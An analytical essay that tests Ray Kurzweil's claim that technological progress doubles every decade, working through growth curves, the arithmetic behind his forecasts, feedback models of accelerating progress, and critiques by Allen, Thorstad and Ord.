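# Does the rate of technological progress double every decade?

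## The claim and what it says in numbers

Accelerating change is the idea that technological progress keeps speeding up. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years. If that is right, the next thirty years will bring far more change than the last thirty, and a task that looks a century away may be only twenty-five years off. The doubling rate also supports Kurzweil's best-known prediction, a "Singularity" around the middle of this century, when change becomes too fast for unaided human minds to follow.

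The idea predates the computer. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the historian Henry Adams used the world's coal output to measure progress and estimated that it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. As a check, he took a 30,000-horsepower ocean steamer of 1905, halved the figure for each earlier decade, and got 234 horsepower for 1835, which seemed accurate enough. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of such predictions, cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who remarked that ever-accelerating technology seemed to approach "some essential singularity". Stanislaw Ulam published the remark in 1958.

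### The wording from 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil equates the "paradigm shift rate" with "the overall rate of technical progress" and says it is "currently doubling (approximately) every decade", which means that the time a paradigm shift takes halves every decade. He adds that the rate of acceleration is itself growing exponentially, so ten years is the doubling time as of 2001 and later doublings should take less time. He estimates that the twentieth century brought about 25 years of progress at the 2001 pace and that the twenty-first would bring on the order of 20,000, or "almost a thousand times" more technological change.

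Kurzweil repeated the claim often, and his numbers changed slightly. In *The Singularity*, a talk for the website Edge, he still put the twentieth century's progress at 25 years' worth and predicted four times as much in the next 25 calendar years. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), a panel discussion printed in *Partisan Review*, he lowered the figure for the twentieth century to about twenty years and said the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) kept both of those figures, added that the twenty years' worth after that would take seven, and rounded the ratio between the centuries to about one thousand.

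The 2005 book also lists as separate principles some claims that the essay had combined. One is that the paradigm-shift rate doubles every decade. Another is that the power of information technologies doubles about every year, where power includes speed, capacity, bandwidth and price-performance (the computing speed a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation). A third is that this doubling is getting faster.

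In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil shifts the law's emphasis to information technologies, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. The accompanying chart plots computing per dollar from 1939 to 2023 and shows a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale. Kurzweil puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. The two figures agree, since a factor of 11,200 is about 13.5 doublings, which take eighteen years at sixteen months each.

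This law is more modest than the one Kurzweil proposed in 2001. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means growth at a constant percentage, but in 2001 he emphasized that the line was not straight. Sixteen months is also longer than the one year he gave then. He still describes progress as accelerating, but in a weaker sense.

### What counts as a paradigm shift

Kurzweil defines a paradigm as "a method or approach to solving a problem", such as shrinking the transistors on an integrated circuit to make computers more powerful. A paradigm works until it has exhausted its potential, and then a paradigm shift, "a fundamental change in the approach", lets growth continue. Kurzweil counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

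Kurzweil also applies the term "paradigm shift" to the appearance of living cells, the new body plans of the Cambrian explosion, the printing press and the World Wide Web. He gives no rule for how large a change must be to qualify and no way of weighing one shift against another, so DNA and the Web each count as one shift.

It is also unclear which interval to measure. In a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plots the gap between one milestone and the next, such as the fourteen years from the personal computer to the Web. On Edge, he instead measures how long an invention takes to spread, saying that a shift like the printing press "took only a century or so to be adopted". These are different quantities, since people could adopt new devices faster every decade even if inventors produced no more of them than before.

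The dates in Kurzweil's essay allow a rough check on the ten-year figure. He writes that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and a few years by 2001. If "a few" means four, shift times fell by a factor of 25 to 50 over a thousand years, which is about five halvings, or one every 180 to 215 years. A ten-year halving time could be right in 2001 only if nearly all of that acceleration came after about 1945. Had shift times halved every decade throughout the twentieth century, a shift in 1900 would have taken some 4,000 years. The claim can therefore only describe recent decades, which fits Kurzweil's use of "currently". A century-long forecast thus relies on about fifty years of history. If shift times kept halving every decade from four years in 2001, a new paradigm would arrive every six or seven weeks in 2051 and every day and a half in 2101.

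The computing list fits this poorly. Kurzweil dates integrated circuits to about 1958 and expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. This single paradigm would therefore last about sixty years, longer than any of the four before it. Kurzweil could count other advances from those years as shifts, and the essay does mention pipelining, parallel processing and memory caching. But he would then also have to count refinements of the same size from the age of relays and vacuum tubes, and nobody has tallied those.

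### Four shapes of growth

Kurzweil uses "exponential" for several kinds of growth that quickly diverge. In the formulas below, x is the level of some technology, starting at 1, and t is the time in years. The illustrative constants make each level double, or very nearly double, in the first ten years.

**Exponential growth** runs at a constant percentage, so its doubling time never changes. The formula is x = 2^(t/10).

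| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

An exponential curve has no special point. Its apparent bend, or "knee", depends on the scale of the graph, so redrawing the curve to end in 1950 moves the knee to shortly before 1950. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", and in 2024 that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s.

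**Double exponential growth** is growth whose percentage rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. For example, if x = 2^(2^(t/10) − 1), with t in years, the growth rate of x doubles every ten years.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 8 | 128 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion |

**Hyperbolic growth** reaches infinity on a fixed date. If x = 1/(1 − t/20), with t in years, the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and the third two and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into twenty years.

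| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | infinite |

Kurzweil borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it refers to a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, but he does not predict hyperbolic growth, which would reach such a point. He wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", and he repeats in his 2024 book that they will not become infinite.

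**Logistic growth**, or the S-curve, starts out like exponential growth, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. Here the ceiling is 100, and the formula is x = 100/(1 + 99 × 2^(−t/10)).

| Year | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1 | 3.9 | 13.9 | 39.3 | 72.1 | 91.2 | 97.6 |

At year 40 the S-curve stands at 13.9 and the plain exponential at 16, a gap that would be easy to miss in rough data. The yearly gains on the S-curve also keep rising until the level reaches half the ceiling, here around year 66, so rising yearly gains do not rule out a ceiling.

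Kurzweil accepts that progress within any single paradigm follows an S-curve. In his account, overall progress is exponential because a new method takes over as each old one flattens out. Fisher and Severini quote the phrase "a cascade of S-curves" for this pattern. Whether a new method always arrives in time is a historical question that the formulas cannot settle.

### Where the 20,000 years come from

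If the rate of progress in 2000 is 1, meaning one year of progress per calendar year, and it doubles every decade, then after ten doublings the rate in 2100 is 2^10, or 1,024. The total progress for the century is the sum of the rates along the way, and it depends on the method of summing.

Adding up progress decade by decade reproduces Kurzweil's figure if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached at its end. The rate is 2 for the 2000s, 4 for the 2010s, and so on up to 1,024 for the 2090s. These ten rates add up to 2,046, and ten years at each gives 20,460 years of progress. The same method gives about 20 years of progress for the twentieth century, with rates of 1 for the 1990s, one half for the 1980s, a quarter for the 1970s, and so on.

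But a rate that doubles over ten years reaches its final value only at the end of the decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1), or about 14,760 years. The same method gives 14.4 years for the twentieth century. Crediting each decade with its starting rate gives even lower figures.

| | Kurzweil | Steps, rate at end of decade | Smooth doubling | Steps, rate at start of decade |
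|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of progress, 21st century | 20,000 | 20,460 | 14,760 | 10,230 |
| Years of progress, 20th century | 25, later 20 | 20 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Ratio of the two centuries | almost, later about, 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Calendar years for the next 100 years of progress | 25 | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Calendar years for the next 20 years of progress | 14 | 10 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Calendar years for the 20 after that | 7 | 5 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

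Of the figures, "about a thousand times" follows most directly from the claim. Ten doublings in a century multiply the rate by 1,024, whatever the method of calculation. "20,000 years" is right as an order of magnitude, which is how the 2001 wording presents it, though smooth doubling gives about a quarter less. A century of progress takes exactly 25 calendar years if each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end, and thirty if the rate rises smoothly.

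Kurzweil's later figures of fourteen and seven years come from a different calculation than the 20,000-year figure. They fall between the last two columns of the table and imply 10,000 to 15,000 years of progress this century.

The figure of 25 years of progress for the twentieth century is higher than a constant ten-year doubling time gives by any of these methods. Doubling in steps of twelve and a half years would produce it, as would smooth doubling about every eighteen years. These longer doubling times make sense if acceleration was slower in the past, as Kurzweil's parenthesis implies. By the same logic, acceleration should be faster in the future. If the doubling time shrank steadily from ten years in 2000 to five in 2100, smooth growth would give the century about 168,000 years of progress. The 20,000-year figure leaves out any shrinking of the doubling time, so it rests on a weaker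 claim than the one Kurzweil stated.

Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s. Long Now's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of a talk Kurzweil gave in San Francisco, has the same pattern: 10,000 years of change in the next ninety, 20,000 in the next hundred. If doubling stopped in 2050 and the rate then held steady at 32, the total in steps would be 2,220 years, about a ninth as much. The headline number is mostly a bet on the last few decades of the century. (The summary also speaks of the *last* 20,000 years, which is a slip. By this reckoning the last 20,000 calendar years, nearly all of them slow, amount to only about twenty years at the pace of 2000.)

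*How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, calculates that the 20,000-year figure implies progress grows by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. The blogger thought this could not be right, because the decade from 1992 to 2002 would then have seen as much human progress as all the time from 1,000,000 B.C. to 1992.

The arithmetic is correct, because any quantity that has always doubled every ten years gains as much in the latest decade as in its whole previous history. But as an objection to Kurzweil it is weaker than it looks, since it assumes a ten-year doubling time going back a million years, which is inconsistent with Kurzweil's own dates for paradigm shifts. The strength of the objection also depends on what is measured. The conclusion does seem absurd for human knowledge, understanding or well-being, which the blogger had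 in mind, but it would be unremarkable for Adams's coal output. The objection does show that the claim means little until someone defines "progress".

### What exactly doubles

The rate of progress could mean the amount that technology gains each year, in fixed units, or the percentage by which it grows each year. People don't distinguish between the two in everyday speech, but doubling the first every decade would lead to a very different future from doubling the second.

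The rate of progress could mean the amount of progress made each year. A savings account that pays a constant 7.2 percent a year grows exponentially, and the interest it earns each year doubles every decade. On this reading, Kurzweil's claim is that technology as a whole also grows at a constant rate of about 7.2 percent a year, which would be fast for an economy but slow for computer chips.

Now suppose that each paradigm shift *multiplies* what technology can do, starting from a level of 1. One shift happens in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third, and the number keeps doubling every decade.

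| Decade | Shifts in that decade | Level if each shift adds 1 | Level if each shift doubles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 4 | 8 | 128 |
| Fourth | 8 | 16 | 32,768 |
| Fifth | 16 | 32 | 2.1 billion |

The third column shows the plain exponential from earlier, and the fourth shows the double exponential. The paradigm-shift rate is the same in both, so knowing that it doubles every decade is not enough to work out how fast capability grows. That also depends on how much each shift increases capability.

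Kurzweil's essay supports both readings. The first principle of the law of accelerating returns is that the rate of progress of an evolutionary process "increases exponentially over time". If the rate is measured in fixed units, this means ordinary exponential growth. But he also writes that innovations generally improve computers by a multiple rather than a fixed amount, and that the data show "double" exponential growth.

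The strong reading is hard to reconcile with computing, the field with the best numbers. By Kurzweil's figures, computing per dollar doubled in a year at the 2001 pace. Twenty thousand years at that pace would be 20,000 doublings, which would multiply computing per dollar by a number with more than 6,000 digits. Kurzweil's own forecasts for computers are far lower. For the 20,000 years to mean anything for computing, they must be a count of additions, or of shifts whose effects do not all multiply.

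### The separate claim about computers

Kurzweil's second claim, which is easy to confuse with the first, is about computing speed per dollar. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines and computers and found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26 percent growth a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (41 percent), and every year by 2001 (100 percent). Here it is clear what is growing and in what units, and if the figures hold, growth was faster than exponential.

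However, they show the growth rate doubling roughly every 44 years, not every decade. Computers' doubling time fell from three years in 1930, the middle of the first period, to one year in 2001, so the number of doublings per year tripled in about seventy years. If the growth rate had doubled every decade, the doubling time would have fallen to about nine days by 2000.

Either claim could hold without the other. Progress in computing could accelerate while drugs, engines and buildings improved at their old pace, and the overall rate of progress would hardly change. Or new methods could arrive ever more often across all of technology while the doubling time of computing per dollar stayed constant.

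### What would count for and against each claim

If the rate of progress means the amount of progress made each year, a supporter of the claim needs a measure with a fixed unit whose yearly gains double every decade. Those gains would have to grow steadily by about 7.2 percent a year, over several decades and across technology in general. Slower growth counts against the claim, as does growth that starts at 7 percent and then slows. Rapid growth in one field is only weak support, because Kurzweil was describing the overall rate.

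Someone who measures progress by counting paradigm shifts has to choose the counting rule before looking at the dates. If the rate doubles every decade and a shift took four years in 2001, a shift should take eight or nine months by 2026. The claim would be refuted if shift times stayed level or grew longer, or if the result held for one reasonable list of shifts but not for another.

Under the strong reading, the percentage growth rate doubles every decade, from 7 percent to about 14 and then 28. On a logarithmic chart, this growth appears as a line that curves upward. A straight line, however steep, is evidence against the strong reading, although enthusiasts often present straight lines as proof of acceleration.

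If the claim holds for computers, their doubling time should have kept falling after 2001, to less than one year. Kurzweil's later figure of sixteen months suggests otherwise, but the comparison is rough because the 2024 chart tracks the best price-performance achieved up to each date, while the essay used a selection of famous machines.

Doubling times also distinguish the rival growth curves. In logistic growth, doubling times lengthen even while the yearly gains are still the largest on record. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so a formula fitted to the data reaches infinity at a particular date. If that date passes uneventfully, the formula was wrong.

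## Models of why progress might speed up

Kurzweil attributes acceleration to feedback, in which each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next. Better computers, for example, help engineers design still better ones sooner. This is plausible, but feedback can produce exponential growth, double exponential growth, growth that becomes infinite at a finite date, or a long slowdown, depending on how strongly each advance helps the next.

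### Kurzweil's equations

In a sidebar to the 2001 essay, Kurzweil applies the idea to computing in a small model. He assumes that computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers (W), so V = aW. He also assumes that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, so dW/dt = bV.

Putting one equation into the other gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge grows by a constant percentage, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the starting stock, and V follows the same curve. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law", after the steady doubling of transistors on a chip that Gordon Moore of Intel observed. (His own version has no starting stock. It adds up knowledge from zero, and with no knowledge there is no computing power, so nothing ever happens.)

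Since his data curved upwards even on a logarithmic chart, Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computation, which grows exponentially at a rate n. Knowledge now grows in proportion to N × V, the total computation that people pay for. If N starts at 1, then dW/dt = ab·e^(nt)·W. The growth rate of knowledge is ab·e^(nt), which itself grows exponentially, and the solution is

W = W₀ · exp[(ab/n)(e^(nt) − 1)].

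This is a double exponential, as Kurzweil concludes, but he prints a different formula: V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant times exp(kt²), whose growth rate is 2kt. That rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas in a double exponential it rises by the same *percentage*. *Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small arms, lists the two as separate models, calling the exp(kt²) model a "quadratic exponential" and crediting the double exponential to Kurzweil.

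The printed formula has misplaced brackets. It should read Cb^(Cc^(Cd·t)), which is the form of the curve Kurzweil actually fits to his machines, so the error does not undermine his conclusion. The difference matters for forecasts, though. Kurzweil gives doubling times of three years around 1930, two years around 1958 and one year in 2001. Fitted to the first and last of these, the printed formula gives a doubling time of about seven months in 2072, while the double exponential gives four months. For 1958, the double exponential gives 1.9 years, slightly closer to Kurzweil's figure than the printed formula's 1.7, but three rough numbers can hardly decide which form is right.

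### What the fitted curve implies about spending

Kurzweil fitted a curve to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. The base-10 logarithm of that number is 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11. By this formula, the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rises 3.4-fold over the century.

In the model, the growth rate of V is proportional only to N, so spending on computation should also have grown 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2 percent a year. In 1900 the industry consisted of mechanical calculators and the tabulating machines of the US census. By 2000 it was one of the largest in the world and had certainly grown far more than 3.4-fold. The equations therefore do not fit the curve that Kurzweil uses them to explain. If spending rose much faster than the growth rate, each dollar of computation must have added a smaller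 and smaller percentage to what engineers knew.

### The "conservative" assumption

Kurzweil calls V = aW conservative because innovations usually multiply computing power instead of adding a fixed amount to it. A better circuit and a better processor design each raise speed by some factor, and the two factors multiply.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec works out what happens if computing power (V) does multiply in this way as knowledge (W) grows, so that V = e^W. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, the result is an ordinary Moore's law. If computers alone produce the knowledge, so that dW/dt = V, then V = −1/t, which reaches infinity at t = 0. Moravec thinks the most realistic case is a mixture, in which people keep working at a steady pace while computers contribute more and more, so dW/dt = 1 + V. Computing power then looks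 like a normal exponential for a long time before it curves up towards infinity. Once computers contribute as much as people do, power takes only one more of the old doubling times to reach infinity.

Assuming that V is proportional to W therefore keeps the numbers modest and also keeps growth finite forever. But if innovations multiply, as Kurzweil considers normal, his feedback loop gives an infinite value on a definite date, even without any growth in spending. He has never predicted that. Replying to the writer Kevin Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) compared the Singularity to the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are very high but not infinite.

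### How much existing knowledge helps

Economists have a more general equation that contains these models as special cases:

dA/dt = k · N · A^φ

A is the level of technology, N is the effort put into improving it, which grows at a rate n, and k is a constant. The returns parameter φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps (φ > 0) or hinders (φ < 0) the creation of new knowledge. At φ = 0, existing knowledge has no effect, and a given effort adds the same amount of technology each year. Kurzweil's model has φ = 1, and Moravec's computers-only version has φ = 2.

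Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k · N · A^(φ−1), and everything turns on that last factor.

If φ is below 1, the factor shrinks as technology advances. Growing effort raises the growth rate and growing A lowers it, until the two effects balance and A grows exponentially at the rate n/(1−φ). If φ equals 1, the factor disappears and the growth rate rises with effort without limit, so A grows as a double exponential. If φ is above 1, progress raises its own growth rate, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) finds that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in such models.

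In the table below, k and n are both 4 percent a year and A starts at 1, so technology starts out growing at 4 percent in every column.

| Year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 1.64 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 2.60 | 3.41 | 6.67 |
| 30 | 4.67 | 10.2 | infinite since year 27.5 |
| 40 | 8.86 | 52.1 | |
| 50 | 17.6 | 595 | |

After ten years the three columns are too similar to tell apart with rough historical data. Growth also speeds up in all three. At φ = 0.5, it rises from 4 percent a year to 7 percent by year 50 and eventually levels off at 8 percent. Several decades of acceleration therefore do not prove that growth will keep accelerating.

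Under this equation, Kurzweil's different claims require different conditions. If only the yearly *amount* of progress has to double every decade, A must grow steadily at about 7 percent a year, which is possible with φ well below 1. At φ = 0.5, effort would have to grow by about 3.5 percent a year, doubling every twenty years, for as long as progress keeps doubling each decade. At φ = 0, effort would have to double every ten years.

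The strong reading, on which the *percentage* growth rate doubles every decade, requires φ to be exactly 1 and effort to double every decade. His claim about computers also requires φ to be exactly 1, but effort can grow more slowly. If φ is 0.99 and n is still 4 percent, growth eventually levels off at 400 percent a year, whereas if φ is 1.01, technology becomes infinite after 115 years. The essay gives no reason why φ should be exactly 1.

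Because Kurzweil is forecasting only one century, φ doesn't have to be exactly 1, but it does have to be very close. In the example above, technology in year 50 stands at 140 if φ is 0.9, at 595 if it is 1, and at about 26,500 if it is 1.1.

### Is the knife-edge real?

Economists call a result that depends on one exact value a knife-edge. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a paper on AI systems that help build better AI systems, argues that this knife-edge comes partly from the choice of equation. Nobody has shown that A must enter the equation as a power. If dA/dt = A·log(A) instead, technology grows as a double exponential even with constant effort, and it never reaches infinity.

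Ord tests whether growth reaches infinity in a finite time by adding up the time each small gain takes, which is the size of the gain divided by the speed of growth at the current level, A. If the total time to reach infinity is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote. The total is finite if the speed of growth is A^1.1, but infinite if it is A·log(A). A family of curves between the exponential and the hyperbola, including triple and quadruple exponentials, also has no vertical asymptote, so faster-than-exponential growth need not end in a singularity.

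This makes Kurzweil's claim only slightly easier to support. With A·log(A), the growth rate must rise by the same amount each time technology doubles, without extra effort, and someone would have to show that a real technology behaves like that. The formula also depends on the units of A, since changing the unit changes the logarithm. It needs a natural baseline to count doublings from, and computing speed per dollar has no obvious one.

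Ord's other point, which counts against the infinite cases, is that each cycle of the feedback loop takes time, because someone has to design the new machine, build it and put it to work. If that takes at least two years, there can be no more than 25 generations in fifty years, and the result is finite however large each improvement is. Reaching infinity would require the time per generation to shrink to zero. Ord notes that hardly anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. Researchers treat the hyperbola as a description that may fit for a while and then fail.

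### Joining S-curves together

Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves depends on new paradigms replacing old ones, but his equations describe smooth growth and leave out these shifts. His candidates for the next computing paradigm include three-dimensional chips, nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. He also rejects the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply until they run out of food. He argues that technology draws on its own growing store of tools and on human ingenuity, and that the limits of matter and energy will not constrain it for another century or more.

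But even an endless supply of new paradigms does not guarantee exponential growth. If one arrives every twenty years and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, the total grows by about 12 percent a year. If each ceiling is 100 units higher than the last, growth is linear and the percentage rate falls towards zero. If the ceilings run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, the total never passes 200. The argument holds only if each new paradigm multiplies the previous ceiling by a factor that does not shrink.

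The model also needs shifts to arrive on time, and small differences in how that timing is worded have large effects. If the interval halves with every shift, the gaps might be 40 years, 20, 10, 5 and so on. This endless series adds up to 80 years, so infinitely many shifts fit into that time. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes a model of this kind by Richard Coren, in which a sequence of ever shorter and steeper S-curves ends in a singularity. If the interval instead halves every *decade*, starting from the same 40 years, about 92 shifts happen in the first 80 years. By then they are coming every eight weeks, but their total number is still finite, and remains so at every later date. Kurzweil used the second wording in 2001, with shift times "halving every decade".

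Heylighen doubts that paradigms follow one another in such an orderly sequence. A dominant technology may hold back its rivals until its own progress slows, but most innovations overlap, compete or depend on one another, and they spread at different speeds. Mobile phones and the Web appeared at about the same time, but outside the United States phones spread much faster because they were cheaper and easier to use. Overlap supports Kurzweil's argument in one respect, since a successor that starts early can prevent a plateau, but it also makes the interval between paradigms hard to define, let alone extrapolate.

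Kurzweil chose computing as an example of uninterrupted growth, so its history cannot show that a successor technology always appears. Travel around the world at first sped up in a way that looks similar. According to Heylighen, Magellan's ships took over two years to sail around the world, Jules Verne described a journey of 80 days, a plane in 1945 needed two weeks, and a supersonic plane needed less than a day. But airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and no faster passenger plane has replaced it.

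### The complexity brake

The best-known objection to Kurzweil's feedback argument came from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argue that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories have to become, an effect they call the complexity brake. They add that science moves in irregular bursts, with long stretches of slow laboratory work between insights.

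Their main example is the brain. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their remark that understanding its structure "is getting harder as we learn more". This mattered for Kurzweil's timetable because fast hardware is useless without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) outlines the argument, which gives three ways to get that software: a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a method for duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch.

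The brake is a claim that φ in the general equation is less than 1, and perhaps less than zero. That rules out double-exponential growth, but technology can still grow more slowly. Even at φ = −1, where every discovery makes the next one harder, technology eventually grows 2 percent a year if effort grows 4 percent a year. Progress would stop altogether only if effort stopped growing too.

Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen suggests because its design has to fit into the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Most of the brain's apparent complexity, he concluded, must be repetition. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism", which means being so absorbed in the next obstacle that one cannot imagine progress ten steps on.

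The genome argument limits how long the brain's building instructions can be, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. This difference between having the instructions and understanding the result also weakens an example from the 2001 essay. Critics of the Human Genome Project had calculated that it would take thousands of years at the speed of the early machines, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. Kurzweil was right about that, and it is a good warning against straight-line forecasts. But sequencing is one operation repeated billions of times, which better machines can speed up. Working out what the genes do has been much slower.

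The objection has been a poor forecast of AI progress. AI has advanced by the third route, using large neural networks that learn from data, even though we still lack the detailed theory of the brain that Allen and Greaves thought so important. The brake may well slow progress within a line of research, but researchers can avoid it by changing the question, which is roughly what Kurzweil means by a paradigm shift.

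### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He does not address Kurzweil's model of computing, but most of his objections apply to any theory of runaway feedback. He starts with the burden of proof. Growth rarely keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude, and many things that grow fast for a time later slow down. Anyone who predicts such growth therefore needs strong evidence for it, and showing that it is possible is not enough.

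The philosopher David Chalmers argued that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which in effect assumes that returns do not diminish. His evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing, who designed a computer, and an average person, who did not. Thorstad finds this evidence weak because it is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so it cannot show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement.

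Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, had argued from Moore's law that if capacity doubles every eighteen months under constant effort, each further unit of capacity must be getting easier to add. Thorstad objects that effort was not constant, since chipmakers needed about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971 to keep Moore's law going. In the general equation, if technology grows at a steady rate g while effort grows at a rate n, then φ = 1 − n/g, so steady growth implies φ = 1 only when n is zero. Ignoring the growth in effort therefore leads to an overestimate of the feedback, and readers of Kurzweil's essay could easily make the same mistake.

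Thorstad rightly compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish go first even if the fishermen get better. But growth can still run away when new ideas get harder to find, as Ord shows with a model by the economist Charles Jones. If the researchers are themselves a product of the technology, as AI researchers would be, better technology also means more research labour, and the two effects add up. For example, if existing knowledge enters with an exponent of 0.5 and labour with 0.6, the total is 1.1 and technology in the model reaches infinity in finite time. Diminishing returns prevent this only if they are strong enough to outweigh the extra labour, and whether they are has to be measured.

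The argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process can run as fast as anyone likes and the remaining tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, mines and power plants take years to build, however good the designs are. For Kurzweil's feedback to continue, every slow step must eventually be sped up. Physical limits raise a similar problem. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Ord's view of such models offers a partial defence, because a growth law can hold over a very wide range and still fail near a limit, so how far away the limit is matters more than whether it exists.

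Thorstad also argues that capabilities have lagged far behind hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

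Whether those gains are linear depends on the unit, however. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year is therefore improving linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. Neither unit is the true measure of chess skill, so the same record can support either Thorstad or Kurzweil.

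## Lists of turning points in history

Nobody has measured how strongly existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge across all of technology, so we cannot tell from the models whether progress keeps speeding up. Kurzweil's main historical evidence is more direct. He lists the great turning points in history and shows that they come closer and closer together. If the paradigm-shift rate doubles every decade, the gaps between these events should halve every decade.

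### How the Countdown charts work

Kurzweil published an early chart of this kind in 2001 and several more in 2005, the best known of which is titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each dot represents an event. Its horizontal position shows the number of years between the event and the present, and its height shows the number of years until the next event on the list. In most versions both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten.

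One of the lists, for example, puts the wheel and writing about 4,900 years ago and Greek democracy about 2,400 years ago, so the dot for writing sits at 4,900 years across and about 2,500 years up. The Industrial Revolution came 225 years before the present and modern physics 125 years later, so the dot for the Industrial Revolution sits at 225 across and 125 up.

The dots lie close to a straight line from the birth of the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, to the transistor, because the gap after an event is usually about half the event's age. Nearly every gap on this list is between a third and three-quarters of the event's age, so each event is roughly twice as old as the next. Evenly spaced events would give a flat line, so the slope shows that the listed events get closer together over time.

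In September 2005 the blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line on a chart with two logarithmic axes cannot be extended, because the time axis counts back from the present and cannot show future dates. He wrote that the chart was only meant to show that change "has in fact accelerated in the past". For a forecast he would plot the paradigm-shift rate against ordinary time, and he pointed to another chart showing how quickly people adopted the television, the telephone and the mobile phone.

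Kurzweil is right about the axes, but his reply means that the Countdown charts cannot support a forecast. The adoption times he offers in their place measure something else.

### Where the dates come from

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) could not find the source of the dates in one of Kurzweil's charts. The dates in another, "Canonical Milestones", clearly come from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks the data point to the opposite of a singularity.

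*Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) combined thirteen lists of major events, with 302 dates in total. The lists include Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list that the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for Modis. Modis sorted the dates into time bins that grow wider towards the past, choosing the widths so that each bin contained one cluster of dates, and used the peak of each cluster as a milestone. This produced 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to a joint entry for the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995.

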